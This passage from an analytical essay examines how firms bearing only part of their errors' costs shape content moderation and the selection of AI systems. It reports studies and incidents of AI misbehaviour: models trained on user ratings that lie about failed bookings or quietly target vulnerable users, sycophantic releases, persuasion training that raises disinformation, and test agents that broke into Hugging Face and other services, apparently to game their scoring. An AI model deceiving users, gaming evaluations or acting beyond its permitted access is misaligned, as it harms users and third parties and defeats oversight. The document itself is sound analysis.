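Appeals provide a partial check on these figures. Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms in the first two years of the DSA, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This reversal rate isn't the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right.

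The number of reversals still gives a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals. If every reversal was an admission of error, at least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong by the platform's own standards, no matter who chose to appeal. If the platform had promised an error rate below 3 per cent, it broke that promise unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as goodwill.

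User reports give a similar minimum for the number of missed posts. If the same platform removed another 140,000 posts only after users reported them, its systems caught at most 88 per cent of the posts that broke the rules.

A platform can lower its count of known mistakes by refusing more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues point out that EU rules don't define accuracy, so a platform may report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned. A platform that rejected every appeal would score 100% on that measure.

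### One reviewer for both errors

Under the DSA, users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) is especially useful because the same reviewers judged both kinds of error against the platforms' own rules. In the year to March 2026 they found that platforms had been wrong in 52 per cent of disputes over removed posts and 63 per cent of disputes over posts left up. The balance varied greatly by subject:

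| Subject | Removals judged wrong | Decisions to leave posts up judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods, such as drugs and guns | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |
| Adult nudity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Harassment and bullying | 43% of 40 | 37% of 79 |
| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |

Platforms seem to remove too many posts about drugs and guns and too little hate speech. This may be because a post selling drugs is more likely to get a platform into trouble with the police, but the rules on hate speech are also harder to apply.

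The sample is far from random. Campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up, and they presumably chose clear violations. In 72 per cent of all rulings, the user won automatically because the platform failed to supply the content, and the percentages above exclude these rulings. Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, though its findings are critical of Meta.

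### Laws that penalise only one error

A platform that can be fined for illegal posts faces a similar problem to the lender's. Suppose leaving up an illegal post costs it €19 in expected fines, and removing a legal one costs it €1 in lost activity. The platform will then remove any post with more than a 5 per cent chance of being illegal. Adding a penalty of €18 for each wrongful removal would raise that cut-off to 50 per cent.

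Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) created this kind of imbalance from 2018 until the DSA replaced it in 2024. It threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, but set no fine for removing legal ones. In the first half of 2018, YouTube acted on 27 per cent of the complaints it received under the law and Twitter on 11 per cent, although critics had expected platforms to delete whatever people reported.

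Those rates don't measure how many of the removals were wrong. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, reported in 2024 that between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent of the deleted comments it sampled from Facebook and YouTube were legal. But the samples came from France, Germany and Sweden, and Sweden had no such law. Platforms also delete a lot of legal material, such as spam, under their own rules. The European Commission says 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms.

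Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that NetzDG also made posts less hateful and reduced hate crimes against refugees in places where many people used far-right social media.

Evidence of over-removal is better under American copyright law. A host is safe from damages if it promptly removes material after a copyright notice, but may have to pay if it ignores the notice. The sender of a mistaken notice is liable only for knowingly misrepresenting the facts. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 per cent of the sampled requests targeted material that clearly wasn't the work in question, and another 28 per cent were doubtful for other reasons.

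YouTube goes further than the law requires by automatically matching uploads with copyrighted works. The system made 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million and won 60 per cent of those disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims were wrong. That is 0.3 per cent of all claims, but most uploaders never dispute a claim, either because it is right or because they don't want to risk a legal fight.

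The clearest case is FOSTA, a 2018 American law that removed part of websites' immunity for content connected with prostitution and sex trafficking. Within days after Congress passed it, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including ordinary dating advertisements. The threat of prosecution was enough to cause this, since federal prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once by March 2021, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Craigslist charged nothing for most personal advertisements, so it had little to lose by dropping them. Facebook and YouTube would have lost far more by deleting every post that somebody called hateful, which may be why NetzDG had a smaller effect than its critics feared.

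### Meta changes the balance

In January 2025 Meta chose to miss more harmful posts in order to remove fewer legitimate ones by mistake. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said that Meta's filters would need a higher confidence level before removing a post. They would search only for serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and Meta would wait for users to report the rest. Zuckerberg conceded that the company would "catch less bad stuff". Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct.

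Meta reported that wrongful removals fell quickly. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the United States had halved, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75 per cent. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain how it had calculated the first figure.

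EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. Meta had said that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. Even at the higher rate, eliminating every mistake would explain only about 1.5 million of the 4 million drop. The other 2.5 million must reflect looser rules, less searching or fewer hateful posts.

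It is unclear how much more harm people saw as a result. Violent content and harassment rose somewhat on Facebook, but Meta reported little change in most other categories. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that the new rules changed what counts as a violation. Meta's estimate of missed posts therefore excludes any insult that Meta now allows, however much it upsets the person it targets.

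The change moved harm from speakers to the targets of abuse. Meta was responding to political pressure, mainly from American conservatives who accused it of censorship, rather than to new legal liability. Searching less may also have saved money. Meta continued to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for reports, an exception that fits CARE, given the lawsuits over harm to children described earlier.

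### More common, less measured or slower to be fixed

In lending, errors that the firm doesn't pay for are the more common kind, at least near the cut-off, though this does not always hold elsewhere. For every default a lender avoids by rejecting applicants with a 9.1 per cent risk of default, it turns away ten people who would have repaid. On Facebook, missed harmful posts far outnumber wrongful removals, but harmful posts are hard to find, so a platform that gave both errors equal weight might still miss more posts than it wrongly removed.

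The evidence is stronger that firms measure these errors less. Meta has published estimates of how many people see harmful posts since 2018, when governments and advertisers were pressing it to remove more. It published its worldwide precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, only in late 2025, after the political pressure had reversed. Lenders could estimate how many good applicants they reject by approving a few at random, but they rarely pay to find out. Public agencies can also stop counting. The number of credit report complaints published by the FTC fell by 93 per cent for 2025, which Money traced to the end of a data-sharing arrangement with the CFPB. Still, it would be hard to observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid even if the lender had to pay for its mistakes, so the difficulty of checking explains part of this pattern.

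Correction also tends to be slow when delay costs the firm little, as it did for Experian. Platforms don't have to follow the rulings of Europe's dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 1,000 rulings on complaints from three campaign groups, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Victims of sexual images shared without consent also struggle to get them removed. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) says that websites removed 64 per cent of such images after a French hotline reported them, compared with 97 per cent of all the illegal content it reported.

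Companies in the same legal position can behave very differently. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. TikTok's final handling of a post matched the body's decision in almost 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. Both companies can ignore these rulings at little direct cost, so the share of the loss each firm bears can't explain why only Meta usually does.

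## What the selection effect means for the alignment of deployed AI

A moderation system that leaves up a lot of hate speech may still do what its deployer wants, so whether it is aligned depends on whose wishes count. The deployer wants profit and no trouble, the user wants help, and everyone else has an interest in how the system affects them.

The interests of deployers, users and third parties often agree, but conflicts are easy to find. A shop's chatbot that talks a customer into a useless warranty helps the shop but harms the customer. A writing assistant that produces 50 fake reviews for a restaurant serves its user at the expense of a competing restaurant nearby. An airline chatbot that tells passengers about refunds the airline would rather keep quiet serves the passengers against the airline's wishes.

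Alignment with everyone affected can't mean pleasing everyone, since a lender that correctly refuses a loan will disappoint the applicant. A rough test is whether a system's total benefits outweigh its harms, although people disagree about how to value things like privacy.

When a firm chooses AI systems by profit, it tests whether they serve the firm. This also tests whether they serve users, to the extent that unhappy users leave, but it tests the systems' effect on third parties only if those parties can make the firm pay.

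### A thousand possible systems

Suppose engineers could build 1,000 systems, each of which would bring its firm 10. Their error costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, so half of them would do more harm than good. The firm would pay the whole error cost for 500 of the systems and a tenth of it for the other 500, with error costs spread the same way in both groups.

Firms deploy 250 systems from the first group, those with an error cost below 10. They deploy all 500 from the second, because even the worst of them costs its firm only 2.

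| | Firms pay 100% or 10% | Firms pay everything |
|---|---|---|
| Systems deployed | 750 | 500 |
| Deployed systems that do net harm | 250 | 0 |
| Mean error cost | 8.3 | 5 |
| Firms' total profit | 5,750 | 2,500 |
| Losses left with other people | 4,500 | 0 |
| Society's total gain | 1,250 | 2,500 |

All 750 deployed systems make money for their firms, but a third of them do net harm. The firms' accounts record an average loss from errors of 2.3 per system, while the true average is 8.3. A firm that looked only at its own accounts would think its systems were working well.

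Selection by profit still does better here than chance, since 750 systems picked at random would have a mean error cost of 10. But it screens only half of the candidates. Making firms pay somewhat more may not help. If the lower share rose from 10 to 50 per cent, firms would still deploy all 500 systems in that group. At 60 per cent they would drop about 83 of them, and a quarter of all deployed systems would still do net harm.

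The example assumes that firms know the error costs, that all systems are equally useful, and that the firm's share of those costs is unrelated to how harmful a system is. If each system brought in 20 instead of 10, none of them would do net harm. Nobody has measured the real distribution, so the one-third figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

### Which errors developers train away

Firms can also improve a system after choosing it. Suppose a firm can halve any system's error cost by spending 2. A firm that pays for all errors will do this whenever the error cost is above 4. A firm that pays a tenth never will, because halving an error cost of 20 saves it only 1. Among the 750 deployed systems, the mean error cost falls from 5 to 2.9 where the firm pays for all errors and stays at 10 where it pays a tenth.

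Developers also have to measure an error before they can train a model to avoid it, and some errors leave no data. A lender, for example, doesn't find out which rejected applicants would have repaid. Catalini and colleagues call output "counterfeit utility" when it scores well on a firm's measures but doesn't do what people wanted. They also argue that alignment needs constant upkeep, so it decays if agents become more capable while human oversight stays the same. They expect an AI that checks another AI to share its blind spots.

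OpenAI's account of its tests before launching a model in early 2025 only partly fits the hypothesis. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and for the most advanced models they included cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most victims of such attacks would be third parties. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI was therefore strictest about some harms to third parties, perhaps because it feared a disaster or new regulation, and laxer about sycophancy, a harm that its own users tended to enjoy.

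### Training on users' approval

Users' ratings cost a developer almost nothing, which makes them attractive as training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

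In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

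The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and treated everyone else properly. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of missing these vulnerable users entirely. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in this model.

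Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked only in part. First, they had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Second, they mixed in ordinary safety data, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

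The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers concede that one setting was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small. Later work with people makes the basic incentive more plausible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model made people more certain they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

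The harm from AI flattery is partly an internality, meaning a harm that people do to themselves without taking it into account, as with feeds ranked for engagement. Flattery also harms the friend or partner who never gets an apology. But the experiments didn't measure whether people would pay for flattery over several months.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

OpenAI encountered this problem when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

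Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI decided to trust the users and released it.

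On the night of Sunday 27 April the company altered the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the old version. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users' ratings were good.

The case supports one step of the argument, because OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the experts' doubts. It also counts against the idea that developers ignore harms that fall on others, since OpenAI reversed the update within days, without a lawsuit and despite good ratings. But the flattery was unusually easy to notice, and a milder version might have stayed in place.

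Customers can also resist a correction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported cutting sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent in tests designed to provoke them. So many people complained about losing GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying users within days. Some of them missed its warmth or its writing style, so the loss of flattery can't explain the whole reaction.

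### Competing for an audience

Sellers have a similar incentive to use whichever model persuades best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. Twenty audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages at a time, and the models learned from the winners. In one version, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

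The results for that version are below. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the training had made the model no more persuasive.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem before training | Problem after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
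| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by 29 per cent while its posts became more popular. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised deception by 5.7 per cent.

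Most of these changes are small in absolute terms. Llama wrote misleading sales pitches for about three more products in every 1,000. If each percentage is based on one message for each of the 1,024 test items, only the large rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly too big to be chance. Qwen's sales pitches became somewhat more misleading but not noticeably more persuasive, which suggests that the training itself can cause the problem even when deception brings no advantage.

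El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. So the gain in persuasiveness was real, but we can't tell from this whether the false claims caused it.

The simulated customers could never discover that a product was worse than promised, return it or sue, so the seller bore none of the cost of errors. The experiment therefore can't show how much it would help to make the seller bear some of that cost. Researchers could find out by subtracting a penalty from the training reward for every misleading pitch and varying the size of the penalty.

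### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a developer's own test harmed companies that had no part in it. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't yet know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing them internally with some safeguards reduced.

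The agents breached Hugging Face and four other services, all of them third parties. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI seems not to have known that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

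OpenAI's known costs were mostly for its own investigation and repairs. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company used 3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips to search its records. Experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, although the computing time may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget. The company also paused some training for two weeks and adopted new security rules (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). These costs give OpenAI a reason to prevent another break-in, but they don't compensate the victims.

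Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing to help the platform's community build cyber defences. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reports that Delangue described "good conversations" with OpenAI at the end of July but no agreement. Novak took Delangue to be hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight such a company in court. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells computing at a 70 per cent margin, so if the request refers to retail prices, it might cost OpenAI only about $30 million.

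A government can sue when a victim won't. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived the public about safety and that its practices were a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Forlini reports that Anthropic did find three unrelated incidents of the same kind when it searched its own records.

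A court could take away what a developer gained instead of awarding damages for the harm it caused. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping a safeguard, and the resulting break-in costs its victims $10 million. The developer would still be $40 million ahead after paying full damages, but it would keep none of the savings if the court took away its gain. A court could also do this when nobody can measure the harm, but it would have to work out how much OpenAI gained, which is difficult for an internal test of a model that had no customers.

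The break-in shows that a company can cause third-party costs without selling anything. It isn't evidence about ORDER, since OpenAI wasn't choosing which product to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had warned of such costs six months earlier, and recommended that outside auditors examine how companies use models internally as well as the products they sell.

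The incident is mixed evidence for CARE. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' records was basic practice, and OpenAI evidently did too little of it. But the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems before they attacked Hugging Face. A company that neglects a danger to itself may have underestimated that danger, in which case making it pay for outsiders' losses would have had less effect.

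### Reasons to doubt the effect

The thousand systems in the example were separate products, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell a few general models for thousands of purposes. When a paying customer demands a more careful model, people who have no influence over the developer may therefore benefit too. Suppose one model serves both a software company and an employer screening job applicants, and errors cost 12 in each use. The developer bears all of the cost in the first use and a tenth in the second. If spending 2 would halve the cost of errors in both uses, the developer would save 6.6 and go ahead. The applicants would benefit, even though the screening use alone would save the developer only 0.6, which is too little to justify the spending.

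This objection depends on how well good behaviour carries over from one use to another. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits from one setting often appeared in others, and good habits may well spread too. But their therapy model also learned to treat two kinds of user differently, so a model can be honest with the people whose reactions affect its training and dishonest with the rest. A deployer can also add its own instructions or further training, and a general model's good behaviour won't stop an employer from setting a cut-off that rejects too many applicants.

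Developers also fear scandal and regulation, which can give them a reason to prevent harms that no customer would notice. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when the Hugging Face story broke, and Forlini expected the company's handling of it to affect the share price. A single incident can lead a coalition of state attorneys general to demand answers, even if the direct damage is small. Famous developers may therefore bear more than 100 per cent of the cost of a spectacular failure. Fear of scandal and regulation protects people much less against errors that are small, scattered and hard to trace.

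The most damaging objection is that misalignment may come from imperfect training, no matter who bears the losses from errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval in the usual way and had people check their answers under time pressure. The training made people 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers on reading questions and 18 points more likely on programming questions. Customers who buy a program that doesn't work will complain or leave, so the developer has a strong reason to prevent this, but it happens anyway because the training rewards answers that look right.

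The agents at Hugging Face seem to fit that account, because they were trying to find out how they would be scored. Making developers pay for the harm would still give them a reason to look for better training methods, but it wouldn't guarantee that they find any.

### Measured, inferred and conjectured

The argument from error costs to misaligned AI has several steps, and the evidence for them is of very different kinds.

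| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some firms pay for only a small part of the harm from errors | Measured in a few industries | Refund and complaint records |
| Those firms deploy more systems, or deploy them earlier | Inferred | Models and comparisons with other possible explanations |
| Developers train away the errors they pay for first | Inferred | Experience with banks and credit bureaus |
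| Training on approval can teach manipulation | Measured in simulations | Williams and colleagues |
| People prefer answers that flatter them | Measured with real people | Cheng and colleagues |
| Competition makes commercial models less honest | Conjecture | Small simulations with mixed results |
| Deployed AI is less aligned with everyone affected as a result | Conjecture | No direct test |

To test the last step, researchers would need to compare the harm that deployed systems do to outsiders with the harm that systems companies built but shelved would have done, but companies rarely disclose what they shelved. A more practical test would compare versions of the same model that a developer had adapted for different customers, only some of whom pay for harm to others.

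### Wider arguments about competition

Two well-known arguments reach more pessimistic conclusions from similar premises. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve much as living things do. Evolution needs variation, a way for traits to persist, and differences in success. AI development has all three because companies build many models and base new ones on those that did well. Hendrycks expects deceptive or power-seeking systems to spread if they win more business, even if nobody wants them to.

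Firms chose only once in the thousand-system example, but in this argument they choose repeatedly. Suppose harmful systems make up a third of those in use, and their use grows by 50 per cent a year while that of the others grows by 40 per cent. After ten years the harmful systems will make up about half. A modest advantage is enough to produce this shift, but the shift takes time, and courts, regulators or customers may remove the advantage before then. Developers also choose deliberately which traits to keep, as dog breeders do, so the result depends on what they reward. Hendrycks replies that competition limits how freely they can choose. The evidence so far is thin, since in El and Zou's experiment one of the two models became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

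*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that doesn't depend on harmful systems being selected for deployment. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that as AI takes over this work, companies and states will have less reason to look after people's interests, even if each system obeys its owner. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies might pay less attention to voters, as some oil-rich governments do now. This is conjecture about the long run, and elections or wide ownership of AI companies could prevent it. Making firms pay for their errors would do little to prevent it, because every system in this scenario works as its owner intended.
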